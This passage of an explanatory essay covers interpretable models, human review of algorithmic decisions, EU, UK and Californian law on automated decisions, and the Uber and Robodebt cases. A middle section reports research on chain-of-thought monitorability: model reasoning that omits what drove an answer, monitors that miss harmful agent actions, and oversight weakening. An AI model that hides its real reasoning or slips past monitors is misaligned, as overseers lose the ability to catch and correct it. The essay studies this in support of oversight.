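The last is information the model never had, like the fire at the café. The driver might produce a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker uses it optimally. That condition matters in practice, because most of the bail judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm, even though they had information it lacked.

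### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, organisations should use models that people can understand instead of trying to explain black boxes.

Her main objection concerns faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches what the model computes. If an explanation matched perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and the bank could use it instead. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a reviewer cannot know whether the case in front of her belongs to the other 10%.

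An explanation can predict every output correctly and still give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret risk score used by courts. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model to imitate COMPAS, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model can use race to imitate a score that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS is such a score. If it is, a judge who rejected a defendant's score because the explanation read "high risk because he is black" would be rejecting reasoning that COMPAS had not used.

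Other explanations are too incomplete to be right or wrong. A heatmap highlights areas of an image but does not show how the model used them. Rudin shows two heatmaps for one photograph that look essentially the same, although one explains why the photograph might contain a Siberian husky and the other why it might contain a flute.

Rudin also argues that a reviewer with outside evidence needs to know whether the model has already taken it into account before deciding whether to override the result. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to add that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A judge who assumes the score already includes it will leave it out altogether. With a published list of inputs, judges could see what the score leaves out, even if nobody can follow the model. They would still have to work out how far to raise their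 estimates, which is easier with a readable formula.

Long lists of inputs also make data-entry errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 items about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error in a file is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. At the same error rate, a model with three inputs would have an error in about 3% of files.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

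The usual reply is that readable models make more mistakes. Lundberg and Lee start from the premise that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, at least for records with meaningful entries such as age, income and past convictions. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team found mistakes in the data more easily because they could read the results, and their most accurate final models were simple.

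The additive model for pneumonia supports her view, since it was slightly more accurate than the opaque models it was compared with. The German credit data give weaker support. Freiesleben and colleagues report that a tree with at most three levels of questions classified about 73% of applicants correctly, while a tree with sixteen levels classified about 68% correctly. However, 70% of the people in the data were good risks, so approving everyone would have been more accurate than using the deep tree. The deep tree was also grown without any limit, which makes a tree fit its training data too closely. The result shows that a complicated model can be worse than a simple one, but a fair comparison would need a well-built complicated model.

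Human review might make up for a readable model's slightly lower accuracy. Suppose an opaque model errs in 10% of cases and a readable one in 11%. A reviewer who overturns 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones would raise the opaque model's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. If she could catch 64% of the readable model's errors with no more false alarms, she would raise its accuracy from 89% to 91.6%. But visible weights did not help people catch mistakes in the apartment experiments, so there is little reason to count on that improvement.

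Rudin's position is harder to defend for images and language. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. For many tasks that people now give to language models, a short list of rules is not a realistic alternative. The Los Angeles court's assistant had to find facts in long case files, which a score based on a few points for age and income could not do. Students could still check the passages it cited without knowing how it found them.

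### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text seems to offer more than LIME and SHAP, which reconstruct a decision from outside, because the model may use the written steps to reach its answer. Delaney, Guest and Araujo explain in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that AI models, like people, need to think in steps to solve complex problems. If a model writes down a worrying intention, somebody can step in before it acts.

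The text may still leave out what drove the answer. In *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, OpenAI describes tests that change one thing in a model's situation and check whether the written reasoning reveals the change. A bank could run such a test by giving a model the driver's application many times, half of them with a note that the branch manager dislikes lending to drivers. If the model refuses him far more often with the note, the note is affecting its decisions, and reasoning that mentions only his debts is unfaithful.

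Researchers distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a reader can use the text to tell if a model is doing something wrong. Incomplete reasoning can still reveal the problem. A LessWrong post about evaluating chain of thought monitorability points out that monitorability also depends on the reader, so a poor result may be due to the human or automated reader. The post adds that the tests often rely on rules of thumb that mislabel some cases.

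In 2025, the prevailing view of monitoring a model's chain of thought was hopeful but cautious. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended investing in it alongside other safety methods, but acknowledged that it misses some misbehaviour and warned that it might not last. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, report that it has proved effective for detecting misbehaviour, but that new training methods or larger models could change this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability* describes current models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

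More recent evidence is less reassuring. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Its pre-release tests of new models indicate that several properties that make them monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

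The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports a finding that newer models can solve harder mathematics problems without writing out any steps. This weakens Delaney and colleagues' reason for trusting the text, because a model that doesn't have to write its steps down may leave the important ones out of the record. According to Ifeng, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

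The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers agree on standards for measuring monitorability and treat it as a key factor when deciding whether to release a model. The Forum, an industry body, warns that commercial as well as technical pressures could make models' reasoning unreadable.

Even a complete and accurate chain of thought would show the loan officer only how the model reached its refusal, not whether the refusal was right. But she can check its claims about the driver, such as "his debts are 60% of his income", against his bank statements. If the figure is wrong, she can correct it and run the model again. If the model keeps refusing him for new reasons, she has grounds to doubt that debt was ever the real reason.

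### Reviewing agents at speed

Checking one sentence against one bank statement takes a few minutes. An AI agent carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database, and may take hundreds of steps in that time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people cannot meaningfully review so many actions as fast as agents take them.

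Suppose the bank has an agent fetch credit records, write to employers and update accounts. It takes 2,000 actions a day, and ten of them are harmful. An officer who spent 30 seconds reviewing each action would need nearly 17 hours. Even an officer with enough time would stop only six harmful actions, along with about 100 harmless ones, if she blocked 60% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones.

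Mitchell and colleagues describe how users tend to keep approving an agent's requests for permission to continue until they stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Users also have work to finish, so they want the agent to keep going even though they are the ones who are supposed to stop it. The information they need is scattered across plans, tool settings and messages between parts of the system. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed the automatic tests.

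The problem may worsen over time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues collect early evidence that this is also true of AI, including reports of declining skill and vigilance among heavy users.

They propose that developers add pauses at important points, where the user has to stop and think, and displays that help her catch up with what the agent has done. They also propose that organisations using agents train reviewers to notice their own fatigue, rotate them, and keep up their skill in the underlying work. The pauses have to be few, or they will become another stream of requests to approve. It would make sense to put them before irreversible actions, such as deleting a record or sending money, because an officer who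 finds a bad transfer in the log later can no longer override it.

Another answer is to have a second AI system read the agent's actions and reasoning and pass only the suspicious actions to a person. AISI describes this as typical practice, and its *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor can trigger either an automatic safeguard or a human review. Suppose the bank's monitor flags 40 of the 2,000 actions, including eight of the ten harmful ones. The officer can check all 40 in 20 minutes. One in five of the actions she sees is now harmful, compared with one in 200 before. If she is as skilled at judging them as before, she stops about five harmful actions and only one or two harmless ones.

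She never sees the two harmful actions the monitor missed. If the monitor relies on the agent's written reasoning, and that reasoning becomes less informative, the monitor will miss more harmful actions, and she won't be able to tell from her queue. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report drawing on interviews with 25 experts, examined how oversight might degrade as AI improves. The bank could guard against unnoticed misses by adding a random sample of unflagged actions to her queue. It could also have its officers process some applications from start to finish without the agent, so that they keep the kind of experience Allegheny County's hotline workers had gained before their tool arrived.

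## What does the law require: an explanation, a power to override, or both?

European, British and Californian laws treat explanation and override as separate duties, and often give the explanation to one person and the power to override to another. A loan officer may have the power to reverse the decision to refuse the delivery driver a loan without owing him an explanation, or the bank may have to explain the decision without having to let anyone reverse it. None of these laws bans a model merely because nobody can understand it.

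### Human intervention under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them about as seriously, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if they have explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it.

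If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If it relies on a statute, that statute must contain suitable safeguards, but the GDPR does not list them. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, a statute may authorise monitoring for tax evasion. The café owner's right to a human inspector might therefore depend on her country's tax law, assuming that selection for an audit is serious enough for these rules to apply.

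Article 22 does not distinguish between a points list and a learned model. If the bank automatically refused the driver because he scored four points out of ten, he would have the same right to human intervention as if the refusal came from a model with millions of weights.

Article 15(1)(h) gives a person the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making, and about its significance and likely consequences for them. The organisation must provide this information "at least" for decisions that fall under Article 22.

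Both rights therefore depend heavily on whether a human took part in the decision. If a loan officer really decides the driver's case, Article 22 and its right to contest the decision no longer apply. The driver may also lose the right to learn how the model works, although the words "at least" make this debatable. The bank would have an incentive to add a reviewer who signs whatever the model recommends.

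The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their revised 2018 guidelines. The guidelines require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture" and expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. If the officer routinely applies the model's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects Article 22 with an €825 million fine on Uber.

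### When a score is already a decision

Banks often buy scores from other companies, which makes it harder to say who made the lending decision. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, addressed this problem in *SCHUFA* on 7 December 2023. A lender had turned down an applicant after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked about the score, SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but kept the details secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since it only gave information to lenders.

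If the Court had accepted this, neither company would have had to give the applicant a useful answer. The lender made the decision without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost all consumer loan applications from people with low scores. The Court of Justice also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so an organisation must comply with it even if nobody objects.

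After the ruling, lenders will find it harder to avoid Article 22 by putting a passive loan officer at the end of the process. But the Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. If the GDPR had applied to American bail judges, it would have been hard to say whether their 18% override rate showed strong reliance, especially since they rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain.

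The ruling also separates the person who can explain a score from the person who can grant the loan. An agency employee can correct the score or the data behind it, but only the lender can approve the application, so the applicant may need to persuade both.

### What an explanation must contain

The Court considered what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by failing to explain the assessment properly. The court enforcing that judgment needed to know what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

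The Court of Justice ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let her tell which of her data the company used and how. The Court linked this right to Article 22, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision or express their point of view if they do not understand the reasons for it.

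Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would meet this standard, so the bank could not satisfy the driver's request by printing its model's weights. If the bank used a short points list, showing him the items and his points would probably be enough.

The Court suggested that an organisation might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The bank could tell the driver, for example, that it would have lent to him if his debts had been 40% of his income instead of 60%. It could find this out by changing one entry and running the model again, even if nobody understood the model. The duty to explain therefore does not require an organisation to use an interpretable system.

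This kind of statement is at least true of the bank's own model, which may matter because the Court asked for the principles "actually applied". The driver might argue that a LIME explanation describes the wrong system because it comes from a surrogate model.

Trade secrets do not automatically defeat a request for an explanation. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal protected information, it must show that information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. A national law cannot replace this weighing with a rule that always favours the company. Defendants whom American courts assess with COMPAS have no comparable way to obtain information withheld as a trade secret.

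The EU may still change Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an organisation could rely on a contract to justify such a decision even if a human could have taken it instead. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, reported that an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22.

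The existing Article 22 remains the law until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a replacement. The Council agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but Parliament had no position four days later (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). On 17 November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a German news site's running coverage, described the GDPR changes as still only planned.

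### Interpretation and override in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems according to their risk and divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If the bank buys its credit model from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those used to assess creditworthiness, hire staff or decide who gets public benefits.

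The Act would probably not treat either of the tax authority's systems as high-risk. Under its recitals, software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI, so an official's points list would fall outside the Act. Another recital excludes systems that tax authorities use for administrative work from the high-risk category for law enforcement. The driver is more likely to benefit from the Act than the café owner.

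Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must include information such as the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. A loan officer could learn from them that a score of 0.45 means about 45 in 100 such applicants repay, and that the score is less reliable for people new to the country. She could then interpret the output in an ordinary sense without knowing how the model produced it. Article 13 is therefore less demanding than Zarsky's test of interpretability.

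Article 14 deals with human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
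- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts safely

Interpretation and override are separate items on this list, so a software company must provide both a readable display and an override function. Modification is not on the list. The officer must be able to set aside the driver's score and may be able to halt the system, but Article 14 gives her no power to change the weights that will produce future scores.

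Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act and the GDPR require structurally different kinds of human involvement. Many people read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop, whereas the AI Act requires one on the loop. That person must be in a position to intervene, and also prepared and able to do so effectively.

Suppose the bank lets its model refuse applications automatically while an officer watches a dashboard and can stop any refusal. This might satisfy Article 14 if she has the right tools and can use them in time. But if she never looks at the driver's file, the decision to refuse him is still solely automated under the GDPR, and he can ask for human intervention afterwards.

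The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before acting on a match, the deployer must normally have at least two competent people check it separately. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt if the law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

Article 26 requires the bank, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to suspend the system if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk. Only the bank can ensure that its officers are allowed to use any override button the software company supplies.

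Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a human made the final decision, so a bank cannot avoid it by involving a loan officer. But Article 86 does not give the person a right to have the decision reversed. For that, they must use another law, such as the GDPR or national rules on discrimination.

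### When the AI Act's duties begin

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Articles 13, 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit. It postpones them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The stated reasons are late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

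The duties will apply to a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if somebody significantly changes its design afterwards. A bank that installed a credit model in November 2027 and never redesigned it might therefore never have to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for use by public authorities.

The start date for Article 86 is less clear. It is in a different chapter from the postponed articles, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify stand-alone systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then there is no high-risk system for the driver to ask about.

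The amending regulation also relaxes a staff training duty that covers all AI systems. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they need only take measures to support its development. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent. The Commission must now publish guidelines on Article 26 as well, and may use them to explain how a deployer should judge whether its overseers have enough competence and authority.

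### The United Kingdom's Article 22C

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now take solely automated decisions in most circumstances, but they face stricter conditions if they use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity data. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, an opinion piece written before Parliament passed the Act, described the restrictions as "materially relaxed".

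In exchange, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant, solely automated decision. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The right to ask about the logic involved remains in a separate article, as in the EU.

A British bank could therefore refuse the driver automatically without first showing that automation was necessary or that he had consented. No one would look at his case unless he objected. Many people in his position will not object, because they don't know they can, don't know what to object to, or need the money that week and apply elsewhere.

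Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", but it does not fully define the phrase. Organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about people) produced the decision. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful.

In a report on 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). According to Crick, the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view instead of simply following the system's output. Crick, a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission, practical power and enough time to act on that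 view.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also warns that people often don't know AI has affected a decision about them, and that opaque systems make it unclear why they got the result they did. Someone who doesn't know a system was involved is unlikely to ask for human intervention under Article 22C. The committee calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It also wants responsibility for preventing harm to rest with those best able to prevent it, because powerful developers can currently pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

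These are recommendations, and the government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### California's rule for dismissals

California has adopted a narrower law, SB 947, that requires human review before an employer acts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use the output.

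This gives the reviewer's doubts unusual legal force. In California, an employer may not use an output if the reviewer cannot find support for it, even if she cannot prove it wrong. In Allegheny County, by contrast, a hotline worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave a "mandatory" call uninvestigated.

But the law allows the reviewer to corroborate the output with the same data the system used. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because his scanner was idle for 90 minutes. The reviewer opens the scanner log, sees 90 idle minutes and approves the dismissal. If the scanner was broken, the log may not show it, but talking to the worker's supervisor probably would. The law lists personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews as possible evidence but doesn't require the reviewer to consult any of them.

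SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) compares the law with Amazon's account of its practice. In 2018, a lawyer for the company wrote that its system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that it dismissed workers automatically and said supervisors could override the process. In just over a year, it dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at one Baltimore warehouse with a workforce of about 2,500. These figures do not show how often supervisors stepped in, or whether they did so when the system was wrong.

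The employer must give a dismissed worker written notice that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the system's output. He can then ask for a meaningful description of his own data that the system used, but the law gives him no right to learn how the system weighed those data. He could find out that the employer counted 90 idle minutes but not how many it would have tolerated. Earlier versions of the bill would have given him a copy of the previous 12 months of data and allowed him to sue. In the final version, only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a penalty of $500 per violation.

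Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system, the law requires the employer to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This makes one part of enforcement easier, because a prosecutor does not have to prove what a reviewer was thinking.

### Tests for meaningful involvement

Lawmakers and regulators in these places broadly agree that a human signature alone is not enough, but they differ over what else a reviewer needs, as the table shows.

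| | Information | Independence | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines | Considers all relevant data | Has actual influence on the result | Can change the decision | No explicit test |
| EU AI Act | Knows the system's limits and can interpret its output | Stays aware of automation bias | Has authority and support from the deployer | No set minimum |
| Joint Committee, with Crick's additions | Is sufficiently informed | Forms a view that does not simply follow the output | Has permission and practical power | Can act in the time available |
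| California's SB 947 | Uses the system's data or other evidence | No requirement for separate evidence | Can block an output by rejecting it | No explicit test |

Independence is probably the hardest of these to check. Baum and Laux point out that two people with the same power over a decision may think in quite different ways. One radiologist may study a mammogram and the patient's history, then compare her opinion with the AI's, while another may base her opinion on what the system shows her. The value of a second check often depends on this difference, but the form they both sign would not reveal it. Given the results of the X-ray experiment, making radiologists record an opinion before they see the AI's would be at best a partial remedy.

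Time for review is easier to measure but gets the least attention. A bank could give an officer full authority and a clear explanation of every score, then assign her 200 files a day, which would leave her less than two and a half minutes for each in an eight-hour day.

A reviewer could also pass all four tests and still make decisions worse. The bail judges had authority and information, and many of them clearly did not just follow the algorithm, but most would have done better not to override it. SB 947 does not require an employer to show that its reviewers catch errors. Article 22 of the GDPR, its British replacement and the AI Act's article on oversight contain no such requirement either.

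The AI Act comes closest, since it requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively". But the accuracy figures that providers must publish describe the system's performance without a human reviewer. Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. In that assessment they must describe their arrangements for human oversight, but they do not have to report how well those arrangements work.

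Regulators cannot tell from the override rate alone whether a reviewer fixes more errors than they create. The reviewer in the earlier example overrides the system in 105 of 1,000 cases, fixing 60 errors and creating 45. A reviewer who overrides 105 of the same 1,000 cases at random will fix about ten errors and create about 95. Both have the same override rate, and both have had actual influence on the results.

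To tell them apart, an organisation needs old cases with known outcomes. It could mix these into a reviewer's normal queue, including some where the system's output was wrong, and count how many right and wrong outputs she overturns. A lender would have to rely mainly on applicants it approved, since it cannot observe whether those it refused would have repaid.

Crick argues that organisations should have to support claims of meaningful oversight with evidence. He cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, which found that the policies often assume people can do things that research suggests they cannot do reliably. Under SB 947, an employer whose reviewers have never rejected an output can send a dismissed worker the same notice as an employer whose reviewers catch most mistakes.

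## Does interpretability make anyone answerable for a decision?

Suppose the dismissed warehouse worker asks for his data and learns that the system counted 90 idle minutes on a day when his scanner was broken. He now understands the decision, but nobody has had to answer for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an employer or a tax authority, and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The worker can ask for information but cannot impose consequences himself, so he has to persuade a forum to act, in his case California's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor.

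Interpretability mostly helps to explain the decision. If the tax authority uses the points list, a judge can see at once that the café owner got three points for deductions above 40% of her income. The judge may then ask why the authority chose 40%, and only an official can justify that choice. The law determines whether the judge has jurisdiction and what she can do about a bad answer.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, divides a full explanation of a decision into the reasons for it and the official or institution responsible for it. An interpretable system supplies the reasons, but the points list doesn't record who chose the 40% threshold or who ignored a warning about it. Caputo, who writes about US government agencies, treats the ability to understand government as necessary for accountability, since nobody can properly contest a decision that they cannot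 understand or trace to anyone.

Uber and the Australian government both ran systems with rules that were easy to state, so their failures show how much this precondition for accountability helps people.

### Uber's driver deactivations

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended European drivers when it flagged them for possible fraud or when their customer ratings fell too low. If the ratings stayed low, it closed their accounts permanently, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The suspected fraud included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

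Anyone can understand a rule that closes accounts with persistently low ratings. One part of the fraud rule, "Suspend anyone the software flags", is also clear, but the software's method for recognising a needless detour may have been complicated.

Uber's staff presumably knew what triggered a deactivation, since somebody had to set the triggers. Drivers knew less, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that Uber had not told them enough about its automated decisions. Uber could have required an employee to look at each case before the driver lost access. Instead, the deactivations took effect without anyone's approval. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention."

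Uber disputes some of this. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and a chance to object, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helped the drivers, says in *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) that they got no warning and no chance to appeal.

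Uber also argues that the case affected few people, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. But with so few drivers, human review would probably have taken little work. An employee who spent an hour on each driver would have finished in about three weeks. Reviewing the temporary suspensions as well could have taken much longer.

The drivers eventually found a forum when a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French regulator in 2020 on behalf of 171 of them. The case went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000, about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4% (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). Uber has appealed, and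 no court has yet given a final ruling. The company had already stopped the practice, so the fine came too late to protect these drivers.

The authority's main finding was that Uber had made decisions without the human involvement that the GDPR requires. It did not have to prove that the software was hard to understand or that any particular driver deserved to keep his account.

Other drivers had already gone to court in the Netherlands over decisions that included dismissals. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed those decisions, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers. The court also refused to let Uber withhold relevant information on trade-secret grounds, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection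 rights* (2023).

Uber still did not give two of the drivers a proper explanation of their dismissals. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that a lower court then ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. These drivers needed a court with power over Uber before they could insist on an explanation, although people often expect an explanation to help them hold a company to account.

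### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied an even simpler rule to far more people. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. The law based each benefit payment on what the person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a longer period, often a whole year. If someone did not explain a mismatch between their reported earnings and the tax office's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights and treated the results as real earnings. The overview of a later public inquiry's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the procedure.

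A student might earn A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then study and claim benefits for the other half while earning nothing. Averaging her A$20,800 (13 × A$1,600) over 26 fortnights gives A$800 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$300, the software calculates that she was overpaid (800 − 300) × 0.5 = A$250 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$3,250 in total. A 10% penalty brings the bill to A$3,575, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

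Officials understood the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. Policy staff warned that the debts might be wrong. The department raised the need for new legislation with Human Services throughout January and February 2015, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Ministers received the same advice in a February briefing. But Cabinet approved a proposal, submitted in March, that didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

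The ministers in Cabinet could have stopped the scheme, but the proposal hid the rule from them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior Human Services official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department who were preparing the proposal.

Early results should also have caused concern. Human Services planned 866,857 reviews, whereas its staff had previously checked about 20,000 files a year by hand. A 2015 pilot indicated that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Managers focused on savings and the number of completed reviews.

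Front-line staff saw the mistakes too. In January 2017, a long-serving employee told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts and that staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already supplied. Robodebt's staff understood the calculation and had evidence on file but had no authority to use it, whereas the hotline workers in Allegheny County could act on what they knew about a family even though they could not see how their score worked.

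Several outside bodies also had a chance to intervene. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office during the investigation. A tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous individual appeals, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes, but the department kept using it for everyone else. Critics were publicly saying by the end of 2016 that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

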